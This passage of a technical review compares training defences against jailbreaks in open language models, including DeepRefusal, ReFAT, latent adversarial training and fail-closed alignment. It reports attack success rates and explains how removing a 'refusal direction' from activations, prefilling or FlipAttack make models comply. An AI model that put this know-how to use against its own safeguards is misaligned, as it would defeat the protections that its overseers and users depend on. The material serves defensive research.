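The table compares the attack success rates for DeepRefusal, the original models, and prefix training alone on the same data. For the ablation attack, the researchers computed a new refusal direction on each trained model. They didn't report results for this attack on Mistral.

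| Model and training | Human-written | CodeAttack | GCG | Ablation | Prefilling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, original | 7.0% | 87.1% | 24.0% | 92.5% | 86.8% |
| Llama 3 8B, prefix training | 4.5% | 46.7% | 50.0% | 77.7% | 3.0% |
| Llama 3 8B, DeepRefusal | 0.0% | 0.2% | 2.0% | 0.2% | 0.4% |
| Llama 2 7B, original | 7.6% | 49.0% | 34.0% | 90.4% | 30.1% |
| Llama 2 7B, prefix training | 2.5% | 1.2% | 20.0% | 80.6% | 0.2% |
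| Llama 2 7B, DeepRefusal | 0.0% | 0.0% | 6.0% | 36.9% | 0.0% |
| Mistral-7B, original | 82.8% | 86.5% | 82.0% | – | 95.8% |
| Mistral-7B, prefix training | 10.1% | 92.5% | 40.0% | – | 0.6% |
| Mistral-7B, DeepRefusal | 1.5% | 73.5% | 8.0% | – | 0.2% |
| Gemma 7B, original | 10.6% | 89.6% | 46.0% | 78.9% | 17.5% |
| Gemma 7B, prefix training | 2.5% | 73.9% | 2.0% | 77.4% | 0.2% |
| Gemma 7B, DeepRefusal | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

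Prefix training accounts for nearly all the protection against prefilling, as expected, since the attack and the training are almost the same. Ablation during training adds the most protection against CodeAttack and against ablation used as an attack. The defense clearly failed in two cases, with CodeAttack still succeeding on 73.5% of requests to Mistral and ablation on 36.9% of requests to Llama 2. The tests left out PAIR, the attack CAT had done worst against.

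Prefix training and ablation seem to work well against GCG only when combined. On Llama 3, GCG succeeded on 62% of requests after ordinary refusal training, 50% when only one of the two was added, and 2% when both were. A possible reason is that a GCG suffix has to obtain a compliant opening and then a harmful continuation, and each method defends against one of these steps. This is hard to reconcile with the ReFAT results, in which ablation without any prefix training halved GCG's success rate on the same model.

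DeepRefusal made the models moderately less useful. On Llama 3, the MT-Bench score fell from 6.89 to 5.94, but refusal training without ablation also lowered it, to 6.27. MMLU scores stayed within a point of the original on all four models. Over-refusal after DeepRefusal ranged from 8.5% on Mistral to 30.5% on Gemma. The paper gives no rates for the original models, so the increase is unknown.

DeepRefusal also made models more resistant to harmful requests translated into Chinese, French, Tamil, Marathi and Malayalam. On Llama 3, attack success rates fell from between 20% and 29% to below 1%. On Mistral, they fell to between 3% and 6%. Yu and colleagues had found that ReFAT was weak across languages, but the attack in their case kept the request in English and added a suffix that changed the language of the reply.

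### Fixed and recomputed directions

ReFAT recomputes the direction because the model changes during training. If training moves the refusal signal to another direction, ablating the old one no longer imitates an attack, and the model can reach a low training loss without becoming robust. The same problem occurs in image models when one-step attacks weaken partway through training.

DeepRefusal computes one direction before training and keeps it fixed. As in the work of Arditi and colleagues, the direction has to cause refusal when added and prevent it when removed. The researchers tried updating the direction during fine-tuning but found this very unstable, and the new directions often failed these two tests. ReFAT doesn't run the tests, so nothing ensures that the difference it computes between two averages still controls refusal in the partly trained model. Each average is also computed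 from only 32 requests.

Varying p shows what can go wrong with a fixed direction. In the Llama 3 results below, the ablation columns show how often an attacker succeeds by removing either the original model's refusal direction or one recomputed on the trained model.

| p | Ablation, original direction | Ablation, new direction | GCG | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 76.6% | 77.7% | 50% | 20.0% |
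| 0.1 | 56.6% | 79.7% | 34% | 22.0% |
| 0.3 | 11.1% | 73.5% | 22% | 23.5% |
| 0.5 | 0.4% | 3.3% | 2% | 28.5% |
| 0.7 | 0.2% | 0.0% | 2% | 40.5% |
| 1 | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0% | 49.5% |

At p = 0.3, the model resisted removal of the direction it had trained on, but an attacker who computed a new one still succeeded 73.5% of the time. The refusal signal had apparently moved instead of becoming robust. With more frequent ablation, this gap closed on Llama 3, though at the price of more over-refusal. It stayed open on Llama 2, where DeepRefusal at p = 0.5 stopped every attack with the original direction but not the 36.9% with a new one. (Another table in the paper gives 0.2% instead of 3.3% for the new direction at p = 0.5 on Llama 3.)

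The researchers also trained Llama 3 while recomputing the refusal direction, as ReFAT does. Ablating a new direction then succeeded on 75.8% of requests, and GCG succeeded on 14%. They take this as support for using a fixed direction, but prefilling also succeeded 76.2% of the time, although prefix training alone had reduced that rate to 3%. Either this run left out the prefix training or something else went wrong. If it left out the prefixes, it should be compared with the fixed-direction run that also lacked them, in which GCG succeeded on 50% of requests and ablation on none. Recomputing would then have made the model more resistant to GCG but less resistant to ablation.

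A variant with a separate fixed direction for each layer also did badly, with attack success rates of 77.4% for ablation and 68% for GCG. ReFAT also uses separate directions for each layer, yet Yu and colleagues reported that it lowered the success rate of ablation on this model from 53.3% to 10.4%. They tested it by removing each layer's own direction, whereas the DeepRefusal team removed one selected direction from every layer, which worked far better on the undefended model (92.5%, compared with 53.3%). Each method may be robust mainly to the kind of ablation it trained on.

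An independent test of ReFAT supports the same conclusion. Brugere, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *INSEP*, used ReFAT at its default settings to train eight models with 1 to 14 billion parameters, then edited the weights to remove a single direction permanently. On Qwen 2.5 7B, the average harm score on a scale from 0 to 1 was 0.734 with ReFAT and 0.801 without any defence. On an overall score that combines safety, answer quality and knowledge, ReFAT scored below the undefended model for five of the eight models. The paper proposes a competing defence, and the settings may have suited some models poorly. On Qwen, ReFAT raised the harm score under prefilling from 0.101 to 0.528. Brugere and colleagues didn't test DeepRefusal.

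They argue that both methods leave harmful and harmless requests easy to separate in the activations. An attacker with access to the weights can therefore estimate a new refusal direction after training. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) likewise groups ReFAT and DeepRefusal as methods that harden a model's existing refusal mechanism without adding a backup.

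## Training against several directions instead of one

A model trained with one refusal direction ablated can keep its training loss low without becoming robust, by moving refusal to another direction that an attacker can also find and remove. This happened with DeepRefusal when it ablated its fixed direction too rarely.

Training against the new direction as well might only move refusal to yet another one. Two methods from 2026 therefore try to make a model refuse in several ways at once, or resist many different perturbations, so that blocking one route isn't enough to stop refusal. Evaluating these methods requires measuring how many directions refusal occupies after training.

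### Measuring how concentrated refusal is

Suppose a researcher pairs each of N harmful requests with a harmless one, takes the difference between their activations, and stacks the N differences as the rows of a matrix. If refusal depended on a single direction, the rows would point nearly the same way. A singular value decomposition (SVD) tests this by splitting the matrix into perpendicular components. The first component is the direction that captures as much of the differences as possible, and each later one captures as much as possible of what is left. The size of each component is its singular value, written σ₁, σ₂ and so on in decreasing order.

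Two useful numbers follow from the singular values:

$$\text{share of component } i=\frac{\sigma_i^2}{\sum_j\sigma_j^2},\qquad \mathrm{sr}=\frac{\sum_j\sigma_j^2}{\sigma_1^2}$$

The second is the stable rank, which is 1 divided by the first component's share. It equals 1 if all the differences lie along one line, and 4 if they spread equally over four perpendicular directions. The earlier formula for the first tokens of refusals is the same measure, applied to a table with a row for each refusal and a column for each token.

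*Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal*, from April 2025, compares three versions of Llama 2 7B Chat in this way: the original, one trained with embedding perturbations, and one trained with untargeted LAT at the fourth layer. LAT concentrated more of the refusal signal in the first two components, although the researchers had expected it to scatter the signal. The first component's share of the differences rose from 49% in the original to 54% after LAT, and the second's rose from 5% to 20%, for a total of about 74%. With embedding perturbations, the shares were 44% and 5%.

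These shares correspond to stable ranks of about 2.0 for the original model, 2.3 after embedding perturbations and 1.9 after LAT. By this measure, LAT left refusal slightly more concentrated than before, although a single direction still misses a good deal of it because the second component is larger.

### A stronger attack from a more robust model

The researchers then attacked each version by ablation. They computed a refusal direction at layer 14 from 100 pairs of requests, removed it at every layer and token, and counted how many of 520 harmful requests the model still refused. They also tried removing directions computed from one version in another, which is possible because all three started from the same weights. The table gives the refusal rates, so a higher number means a more robust model.

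| Model under attack | Original model's direction | LAT model's direction | Model's own direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 20.4% | 10.8% | 20.4% |
| Embedding perturbations | 24.0% | 13.7% | 38.1% |
| LAT | 25.8% | 16.9% | 16.9% |

Each row shows how well each direction works as an attack on one model. The LAT model's direction was the most effective in every row, and it roughly halved the original model's refusal rate. Each of the first two columns applies the same attack to every model, and the LAT model refused most often in both, so it was also the most resistant to its own direction.

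The last column changes both the attack and the model, which is why it seems to contradict this. The LAT model faces the strongest direction there, while the model with embedding perturbations faces a weak one. The latter's 38.1% refusal rate therefore overstates its robustness. It refused only 24.0% of requests under the original model's direction and 13.7% under the LAT model's. An attacker with the weights could try all of these directions and keep the best. Under the most effective direction tested on each model, the original refused 10.8% of requests, the model with embedding perturbations 13.7% and the LAT model 16.9%.

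Some of these gaps are small. The LAT model leads the original by about two standard errors with one direction and three with the other, but its lead over the model with embedding perturbations could be chance. The paper also concludes that LAT makes a model more vulnerable than the original to its own direction, but the evidence is weak because the confidence intervals for the two rates, 16.9% and 20.4%, overlap.

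The researchers suggest that LAT explores a wider range of activations and so gives the model a more complete representation of refusal, which a difference of means captures better. They also found that ablation worked best at layer 14 in all three versions, so LAT hadn't simply moved refusal to another layer. The attack removed only one direction at a time. Since the second component had grown to 20%, removing both might have done more damage, particularly to the LAT model.

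### Varied openings and stable rank

In the August 2026 study of OLMo 2, Labunets derives the link between repetitive openings and concentrated refusal from the gradient of the loss on a refusal's first token. At the final layer, the gradient with respect to the activation for example i is

$$g_i=W p_i-w_{r_i}$$

Here rᵢ is the first token of the refusal, W is the matrix that turns activations into a score for each token, w is the column of W for rᵢ, and pᵢ is the vector of the model's current probabilities for all tokens. Training moves the activation against the gradient, and so towards w. Refusals that start with 16 different tokens therefore push towards 16 different columns of W, which spreads the changes over more directions.

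Labunets tested whether this carries back to the middle layers, where ablation works best. He took 80 harmful requests that the model refuses with an answer beginning with "I" and paired them with refusals that had between 1 and 16 different openings. The stable rank of the gradients rose overall with the number of openings. It was about 2.3 times as high at layer 7 as at layer 15, so the effect of varied openings didn't fade as the gradients passed back through the network.

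For the more direct test, Labunets fine-tuned the model to refuse 40 harmless chemistry questions, using 1, 4, 8, 12 or 16 different openings. Because the questions were harmless, the refusals had to come from the new training. Some versions learned faster than others, so Labunets compared the first checkpoint of each that refused at least 60% of the questions. With more openings, the stable rank of the activation differences was higher, and removing the refusal direction undid fewer refusals.

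The benefit looks limited. A related test without fine-tuning compared groups of requests whose refusals in the dataset were more or less varied, and Labunets describes the reduction in lost refusals as slight. Labunets also says that varied openings are unlikely to be a complete defence. All the results come from one small model. The attack removed only one direction, and a higher stable rank might just mean that an attacker has to remove two or three.

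The test also favoured the attacker, because the direction came from the same requests used to test it. This makes the comparison stricter in one respect, but it doesn't show how well these directions work on new requests.

### Fail-closed alignment

A fail-closed system goes to its safe state when a part breaks, like a gate that locks when the power goes out. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, first released in February 2026, argues that chat models instead fail open. Suppressing one refusal direction is often enough to make them comply, even if they have several.

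One of its experiments shows what this dependence looks like. FlipAttack, which reverses the word order of a request and asks the model to decode it, succeeded on 82% of requests to a version of Gemma 2 9B with extra refusal training. The attack reduced the activation along that model's refusal direction by 96.4%. Restoring the direction brought the success rate down to zero, while adding a random vector of the same size left it at 80%. (Restoration may force a refusal however the attack works, which a random vector can't rule out.)

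The method builds backups one at a time:

1. Find a direction whose removal stops the current model from refusing.
2. Add it to the list of directions found so far.
3. Fine-tune the model to refuse harmful requests while every direction on the list is ablated.
4. Return to the first step with the updated model.

The main experiments run this loop for ten rounds, each with about 10,000 examples. The first step uses the gradient search that Wollschläger and colleagues developed, starting from a difference of means.

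Removing several directions takes some care if they aren't perpendicular. Suppose an activation is (3, 4, 5) and the directions are (1, 0, 0) and (0.6, 0.8, 0). Removing the first gives (0, 4, 5). Removing the second from that gives (−1.92, 1.44, 5), which has a component along the first direction again. The method avoids this by removing everything in the space that the directions span, which here leaves (0, 0, 5). In round k, the operation is

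$$A_k(h)=h-Q_kQ_k^{\top}h$$

where the columns of Qₖ are perpendicular unit vectors that span the same space as the k directions. The training loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_k=-\mathbb{E}\big[\log f_\theta(y\mid x;A_k)\big]+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(f_{\theta_0}(\cdot\mid x_u)\,\|\,f_\theta(\cdot\mid x_u)\big)\big]$$

The first term trains the model to give the refusal y to the harmful request x while Aₖ is applied at every layer and token. The second is the KL penalty that Sheshadri and colleagues also used. That term is computed without ablation, and λ is 1. ReFAT applies ablation on harmful requests half the time, whereas this method always does so during training. Even so, the trained models refused all the plain harmful requests in the main test, which used no ablation.

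The refusals and harmless answers in the training data come from the model itself. This is meant to avoid teaching it another model's style, which could give it a superficial way to tell harmful requests from harmless ones. On Gemma 2 2B, attacks succeeded about half as often after training on the model's own answers as after training on answers from fixed datasets.

### Robustness and usefulness after ten rounds

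The researchers trained five models and attacked them with GCG, AutoDAN, PAIR, human-written jailbreaks, persuasive rewordings and FlipAttack. The table compares the trained models with the originals and with LAT. Attack success is an average over the six attacks. The XSTest columns show how many of 50 harmless but dangerous-sounding requests the model answered.

| Model | Attack success: original | LAT | Fail-closed | XSTest answered: original | LAT | Fail-closed | MT-Bench: original | LAT | Fail-closed |
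|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 14.2% | 1.3% | 1.0% | 72% | 10% | 46% | 6.0 | 4.7 | 5.5 |
| Llama 3 8B | 10.9% | 2.0% | 0.5% | 98% | 60% | 92% | 6.4 | 6.1 | 6.1 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 40.9% | 3.3% | 1.1% | 98% | 76% | 88% | 6.8 | 6.3 | 6.4 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 47.5% | 3.2% | 4.6% | 100% | 74% | 76% | 6.8 | 6.4 | 6.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 28.5% | 0.6% | 1.1% | 94% | 86% | 96% | 7.0 | 6.2 | 7.1 |

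Averaged over all five models, attacks succeeded 1.6% of the time after fail-closed training and 2.1% after LAT, a difference just short of statistical significance (p = 0.051). The gain in usefulness was clearer, with fail-closed models answering an average of 80% of the XSTest requests, compared with 61% for LAT and 92% for the original models. The drop in answers was largest for Llama 2, which was already the most reluctant to answer.

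PAIR, which had often succeeded against CAT, succeeded on at most 4% of requests to any fail-closed model. The defense's main failure was against FlipAttack, which succeeded on 21.5% of requests to Gemma 2 9B. This attack alone explains why LAT did better on that model.

The way the researchers chose the final model slightly favours these results. Training produced a checkpoint after each round, and they kept the one that best resisted five of the six attacks on a separate set of 50 requests. They made the attack prompts for this set by attacking the original model, so the choice wasn't fitted to the prompts in the final test, but it was fitted to the same kinds of attack.

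Other attacks gave less consistent results. Best-of-N, which retries a request with random changes to spelling and capitals, succeeded on 98% of requests to the original Llama 2 after 7,200 tries and on 14% after training. Prefilling still succeeded on 83.5% to 87.5% of requests to the trained Llama 3, depending on the length of the prefix, but on at most 5.5% for both Gemma models and Qwen. Fail-closed training never shows the model a reply that has already begun to comply, and having more refusal directions didn't make up for this on Llama 3.

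### Whether the directions back each other up

The researchers tested whether the trained Llama 3 had acquired several ways to refuse. They added each of the ten directions separately while the model was answering harmless requests. Five of them reduced the share of requests it answered to below 80%, and three reduced it to below 10%. When the researchers then removed all ten together, the success rate on harmful requests rose only from 0% to 1%.

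As a control, the researchers trained another version in which each round ablated only the newest direction. This model also had several directions that could cause refusals, but the success rate climbed to 97% as the researchers removed more of them. Ablating the earlier directions in every round therefore stopped the model from depending on them.

However, removing the ten training directions is a fairly easy test, because the last round trains the model to refuse with those same directions ablated. An attacker would look for a direction that training hadn't covered. The researchers ran this attack too, using a difference of means or gradient search to compute a new direction on each finished model. The table shows how often the attack succeeded on two of the models.

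| Training | Llama 3 8B, difference of means | Llama 3 8B, gradient search | Gemma 2 2B, difference of means | Gemma 2 2B, gradient search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 92.0% | 93.0% | 91.0% | 93.0% |
| CAT | 0.0% | 13.5% | 0.5% | 1.0% |
| LAT | 51.5% | 23.5% | 56.5% | 37.0% |
| DeepRefusal | 16.0% | 37.5% | 0.0% | 22.0% |
| Fail-closed | 0.0% | 17.0% | 0.0% | 1.5% |

Fail-closed training largely solved the problem of refusal moving to a new direction, although a gradient search still found a direction that worked on 17% of requests to Llama 3. LAT left both models dependent on a direction that a simple difference of means could find. This agrees with the finding that LAT concentrates refusal in Llama 2, but LAT doesn't always have this effect. After LAT, the same attack succeeded on only 7% of requests to Llama 2 and on none to Gemma 2 9B.

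CAT did about as well as fail-closed training here without ablating any directions. Varied openings alone don't easily explain this, because CAT's standard training data uses one fixed refusal sentence, whose first token has a stable rank of 1. Some of CAT's resistance on Llama 3 may come from over-refusal, since that model answered only 18% of the XSTest requests. Over-refusal is a less complete explanation for Gemma 2 2B, which answered 64% after CAT.

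It is also unclear how many working backups ten rounds create. In Llama 3, the first five directions were two to three times as active on harmful requests as on harmless ones, while the last five were almost inactive on both. The researchers suggest that by then the model may have been encoding refusal in a non-linear way that no single direction captures, and they left this for later work. On Gemma 2 2B, robustness stopped improving after about seven rounds.

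The first five directions also responded differently to different attacks. GCG reduced the activity of all five by 10% to 15%. AutoDAN and PAIR reduced the first two by more than half and the other three by 25% to 45%. The researchers conclude that some directions always remain active enough to produce a refusal. But all three attacks weakened all five directions, and none has an objective that rewards suppressing several directions together.

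### Many directions without a harmful target

While fail-closed alignment gives a model more ways to refuse, target-free LAT, from October 2026, trains a model against many ways of being pushed out of a refusal. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Target-Free Latent Safety Alignment* that earlier training attacks are too similar. Targeted LAT always pushes towards a supplied harmful answer, and ablating the refusal direction tends to produce plain compliance. Real jailbreaks can also produce harmful answers as role-play, code or text in another language.

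Earlier LAT is more varied than their description suggests, because PGD finds a separate perturbation for each request. But PGD optimizes them all toward the kind of answer in the training data. Target-free LAT drops the target answer and searches for a set of vectors with large and distinct effects on the model.

The search starts with K random vectors v₁ to v_K, each of length 1. The main experiments use K = 64. The method adds one vector at a time to the activations at layer 10, at every token of a harmful request, and measures how the activations at layer 20 change. It repeats this for a batch of eight requests and averages the changes:

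$$c_k=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big[h_{20}\big(x_i;\,h_{10}+\lambda v_k\big)-h_{20}\big(x_i;\,h_{10}\big)\Big]$$

Here λ sets the strength of the push and N is the number of requests. Averaging matters because a vector that moves every request in a different direction will have effects that cancel out, so cₖ is large only if the effect is consistent. The K averages form the columns of a matrix C, and ten gradient steps adjust the vectors to make its nuclear norm as large as possible:

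$$\|C\|_*=\sum_j\sigma_j$$

The nuclear norm is the sum of the singular values. It favours distinct effects, as an example with two vectors shows. Suppose c₁ and c₂ both have length 5. If they are parallel, both lie along one line, so the singular values are about 7.07 and 0, and the nuclear norm is about 7.07. If they are perpendicular, the singular values are 5 and 5, and the nuclear norm is 10. The sum of the squared lengths is 50 in both cases, so it wouldn't distinguish them.

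The preference for distinct effects is mild in some respects. At an angle of 60 degrees, the nuclear norm is already 9.66, and making the effects fully perpendicular would raise it only to 10. Two parallel effects could also reach 10 if each grew to a length of 7.07, so the search can favor stronger effects over more varied ones.

The objective has no term for harm, either. The method relies on the model normally refusing these requests, so that a big enough change in its later activations is likely to stop the refusal. In one search that Chen and colleagues checked, the share of outputs that were harmful by their threshold rose from 17% at the start to 72% after two steps. They also grouped the harmful outputs by meaning, and the outputs spread over more groups as the search went on. Some vectors led to role-play and others to code or replies in several languages.

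The same run gives a more complicated picture of the activations. Chen and colleagues measured variety at layer 20 with the effective rank:

$$r_{\text{eff}}=\frac{\big(\sum_j\sigma_j\big)^2}{\sum_j\sigma_j^2}$$

With 64 vectors, this measure can be at most 64. It was 55.4 for the random starting vectors, fell to 22.1 after one step and then settled at around 40, so the vectors' effects on the activations were less varied after the search than before it. The search made the vectors more harmful, and the nuclear norm kept them from collapsing onto a few directions.

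Training then updates the model to refuse harmful requests under all of these vectors. For harmless requests, the model learns to match the original model's normal answers while a vector perturbs the trained model's activations. The LAT of Sheshadri and colleagues instead turns the perturbation off for harmless data. Chen and colleagues report better average robustness than earlier latent methods on three models, with the largest gain against an attack that hides requests in code.

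### How much variety matters

Chen and colleagues tested the effect of varied directions by training Qwen 2.5 7B in four ways: refusal training without perturbations, targeted LAT with one direction, target-free LAT with 512 directions, and target-free LAT with the 64 most dissimilar of those 512. They measured harmfulness under attack and how strongly the model favoured a refusal when they added each of the 512 vectors to its activations.

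Refusal training without perturbations reached the lowest training loss but left the model the most vulnerable. Targeted LAT helped somewhat. Using 64 dissimilar directions worked as well as using all 512 on both measures, and either version made the model much more robust than refusal training or targeted LAT did. Chen and colleagues conclude that the range of behaviours covered matters more than the number of directions.

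The comparison doesn't separate these two explanations, because none of the four versions used 64 directions chosen at random. Another of their experiments, which varied K without selecting for dissimilarity, suggests that any 64 might have been enough. Most of the improvement came between 16 and 64 directions, and going up to 512 added little. The gap between targeted LAT and the other versions is also hard to attribute to variety alone, because targeted LAT, unlike the others, uses a single direction and also aims for a fixed answer.

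The method shares a limitation with every approach that adds vectors to activations. Its 64 vectors cover only 64 straight lines around any given activation, whereas the states that real jailbreaks produce probably lie on a complicated curved surface. Chen and colleagues say that linear perturbations can't fully capture this and that stronger robustness may require perturbations that adapt to each input. Their vectors are the same for every request and token, while the PGD perturbations in earlier LAT adapt to the request, so the two methods make different trade-offs.

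Stronger pushes don't solve the problem. On Qwen, raising λ from 5 to 15 made the trained model much more robust, but higher values made it slightly less robust and increased over-refusal. Chen and colleagues attribute this to activations too far from anything the model normally produces.

Target-free LAT also uses gradient search, which ReFAT had removed. Fail-closed alignment searches only once per round, to find each new direction, whereas target-free LAT takes ten gradient steps for every 20 weight updates. Each gradient step must run the batch under all 64 vectors, which Chen and colleagues estimate takes about 64 times as much activation memory as using one vector.

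## Cheaper gradient search, and how the savings are counted

ReFAT replaces the gradient search, but researchers have also tried to shrink it by running it on a pruned copy of the model or by looking for shorter suffixes. The savings reported for any method depend heavily on what its developers count, and published savings over R2D2 range from 5-fold to 1,700-fold.

### Searching on a pruned copy of the model

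He, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates*, speed up LAT for text classifiers, which are language models with an output layer that picks a label, such as "spam" or "not spam". They estimate that eight PGD steps take about two-thirds of the computation in LAT, so even if finding the perturbations took no computation, training would still need about a third of the original total.

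Besides its attention heads, each layer of a language model has a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each token separately. The MLP expands the token's vector into a longer list of numbers, called neurons, and then compresses it again. Leaving out some neurons makes the computation smaller but doesn't change the size of the residual stream, so a perturbation found on a pruned copy also fits the full model. The method has four steps:

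1. Run the model on a small sample of ordinary training data and score every neuron.
2. Rank the neurons across all layers and drop the lowest-scoring quarter.
3. Run PGD on this pruned copy to find a damaging perturbation of the activations at one layer.
4. Apply the perturbation to the full model and train it to give the right label anyway.

The score of neuron j is

$$s_j=\sum_{(x,y)}\sum_t\left|\,a_{t,j}(x)\,\frac{\partial\mathcal{L}}{\partial a_{t,j}}\,\right|$$

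where a is the neuron's activation at token t and the fraction is its gradient. Their product estimates how much the loss would change if the activation went to zero. A neuron with an activation of 3 and a gradient of 0.01 scores 0.03, while one with an activation of 0.5 and a gradient of 0.4 scores 0.2. The method would therefore drop the more active neuron first.

He and colleagues also reduce the compute needed for the weight update. They use representation fine-tuning, which freezes the model and trains only a small correction to the activations at one layer. This suits the pruning because a ranking computed once is less likely to go out of date when the weights don't change.

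They support the score with a bound on how much damage PGD fails to do when it follows the pruned copy's gradients:

$$\sum_{s=1}^{K}G_s\;\lesssim\;C\,\eta\sum_{s=1}^{K}\Big(\sum_{j\,\in\,\text{dropped}}(a_{s,j}\,r_{s,j})^2\Big)^{1/2}$$

Here G is the progress lost at step s, K is the number of steps, η is the step size, r is the gradient at neuron j, and C is a constant. Dropping neurons with small products keeps the right-hand side small. But the proof assumes the neurons left in the copy receive the same gradients as in the full model, so it doesn't account for how the missing neurons disrupt the rest of the network. That disruption could be the main problem when the pruning is heavy.

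### The pruning test

He and colleagues tested the pruning on Pythia-1.4B, a small open model they had fine-tuned to classify film reviews as positive or negative. After adversarial training, they attacked the full model with GCG. An attack succeeded if it flipped a correct label. Before adversarial training, GCG succeeded 97% of the time.

| Neurons dropped during the search | How the researchers chose them | GCG success after training |
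|---|---|---|
| None | – | 26% |
| 25% | Activation times gradient | 33% |
| 50% | Activation times gradient | 89% |
| 75% | Activation times gradient | 95% |
| 25% | At random | 95% |
| 25% | Activation difference | 97% |

Training gave almost no protection when the neurons were poorly chosen. With the gradient-based score, dropping a quarter of the neurons weakened protection only slightly. The attack success rate rose from 26% to 33%, which could be chance because the test used only 100 reviews. On a spam dataset, dropping a quarter reduced GCG's success rate from 26% to 8%. He and colleagues suggest that pruning may have removed irrelevant neurons, giving PGD a cleaner direction to follow. Dropping half raised the rate to 76%, so the sharp loss of protection appears on both datasets.

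Dropping a quarter of the MLP neurons reportedly saves 19.6% of the computation in each training step. This is a little more than one would expect from the parameter counts. The MLPs contain about two-thirds of the parameters, so dropping a quarter of their neurons removes about a sixth of the model, and they are dropped only during the search.

Taking six PGD steps instead of eight, without any pruning, would be a simpler way to save as much computation, but He and colleagues didn't test it. By their formulas, each step accounts for about a tenth of the total computation in this set-up, so dropping two would save about 20%. Robustness might fall only slightly, given that Xhonneux and colleagues got comparable protection on Gemma from a single step.

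The last row of the table shows that, at least on this task, a difference in mean activations is a poor guide to which neurons to keep for a gradient search. Activation-difference scoring keeps the neurons whose average activation size differs most between two classes, here positive and negative reviews. Suppose the neuron with an activation of 3 averages 1 on negative reviews, while the neuron at 0.5 is equally active on both. This rule would keep the first and drop the second, although the second matters more to the loss. The gradient-based score mostly kept neurons in the early and middle layers, whereas activation-difference scoring tended to select later ones, which He and colleagues think may explain why it failed.

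The result isn't evidence against ablating a difference in means, as ReFAT does. ReFAT uses the difference as the perturbation and applies it to the complete model, so it doesn't depend on gradients from a damaged copy. The refusal direction also combines all dimensions of the residual stream and keeps their signs, while the scoring rule scores each neuron separately and ignores sign. Arditi and colleagues had also checked directly that removing the refusal direction makes models comply, but nobody made the equivalent check for the neurons that differ most between film reviews.

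### Short suffixes against long ones

An attacker can make a suffix longer than any used in training, and longer suffixes tend to be more effective. Searching for long suffixes to train on takes more memory and time. In *Short-length Adversarial Training Helps LLMs Defend Long-length Jailbreak Attacks*, Fu, Ding and colleagues (2025) claim that training on suffixes with a length of order √M is enough to resist suffixes with a length of order M.

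The claim comes from a simplified model of how a transformer learns from examples in its prompt. The prompt contains N pairs of a vector x and a number y, where y is always the same linear function of x. It ends with a new x, and the model has to predict the matching y. The transformer has a single layer with a simplified, linear form of attention. The attacker adds M more pairs to the prompt and may move the x in each of them by up to ε. The error under attack is

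$$\mathcal{R}(\theta,M)=\mathbb{E}\;\max_{\|\delta_i\|_2\le\varepsilon}\;\tfrac12\,\big(\hat y_\theta-y\big)^2$$

where ŷ is the prediction. The added pairs stand for the tokens of a suffix, and the limit ε stands for the limited vocabulary from which an attacker can choose each token. Fu and colleagues train this model with a fixed number of altered pairs, M_train, and test it with another number, M_test. They prove an upper bound on the error that depends on the ratio

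$$\rho=\frac{\sqrt{M_{\text{test}}}}{M_{\text{train}}}$$

If an attacker makes the suffix four times as long, doubling the training length keeps this ratio the same. The rule gives the required training length only up to a constant factor, which the theory doesn't fix for real chatbots, so training on 11 tokens (about √120) may not be enough against 120. Training and testing on 20 tokens gives a ratio of 0.22, and keeping that ratio against 120 tokens would take a training length of about 49.

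Fu and colleagues then trained five open language models on GCG suffixes of various lengths. Training on 20-token suffixes reduced the success rate of attacks using suffixes of up to 120 tokens by at least 30% in every experiment. Across the tests, attack success rates rose with the ratio ρ.

The experiments are good evidence that protection carries over to longer suffixes, but weaker evidence for the square-root relationship. Success rates would correlate with ρ under any formula in which they rise with the length of the attacker's suffix and fall with the length used in training. The work also covers only suffix attacks, so it doesn't show whether training on short suffixes protects against rewritten requests such as those from PAIR.

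Shortening the suffix saves computation in a different way from CAT. It makes each pass through the model shorter, but GCG still has to test hundreds of candidates at every step. If the request and target answer take up 60 tokens, reducing the suffix from 120 tokens to 20 cuts the text in each pass by a little over half, from 180 tokens to 80. Shorter suffixes may also need fewer search steps, but CAT's PGD on embeddings doesn't test candidates at all.

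### The published cost ratios

The table lists the main cost comparisons. Several of the ratios are calculated from the papers' own figures.

| Source | Comparison | What it counts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yu and colleagues | R2D2 to ReFAT | Forward passes per update | 1,711 |
| Yu and colleagues | R2D2 to ReFAT | All passes per update | 1,029 |
| Yu and colleagues | CAT or LAT to ReFAT | All passes per update | 8.8 |
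| Xhonneux and colleagues | R2D2 to CAT or CAPO | Passes per training attack | 128.5 |
| Xhonneux and colleagues | R2D2 to CAPO | Passes in the whole run | 299 |
| Xhonneux and colleagues | R2D2 to CAT | Passes in the whole run | 708 |
| Sheshadri and colleagues | R2D2 to LAT | Passes in the whole run | 729 |
| Sheshadri and colleagues | R2D2 to LAT | GPU hours | 36 |
| He and colleagues | R2D2 to LAT | Arithmetic operations per training example | 5.0 to 22.5 |

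### Passes per update

The largest ratio comes from Yu and colleagues, who counted the forward and backward passes each weight update requires. R2D2 takes five GCG steps, each with 513 forward passes and one backward pass. The update itself adds one of each, for a total of 2,566 forward and 6 backward passes. CAT and LAT need 11 of each: ten for PGD and one for the update. ReFAT needs 1.5 forward passes and one backward pass.

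Yu and colleagues conclude that ReFAT needs 1,700 times less computation than R2D2 "in terms of the total number forward and backward pass". But 1,700 is the ratio of forward passes alone (2,566 to 1.5). The ratio for forward and backward passes combined is about 1,030 (2,572 to 2.5). By the same combined count, the tenfold reduction they report relative to CAT and LAT is 8.8-fold.

ReFAT's extra half pass comes from recomputing the refusal direction on 32 harmful and 32 harmless requests every four updates. With a batch size of 32, the model trains on 128 requests in that time, so the extra cost per request is

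$$\frac{32+32}{4\times 32}=0.5\ \text{forward passes}$$

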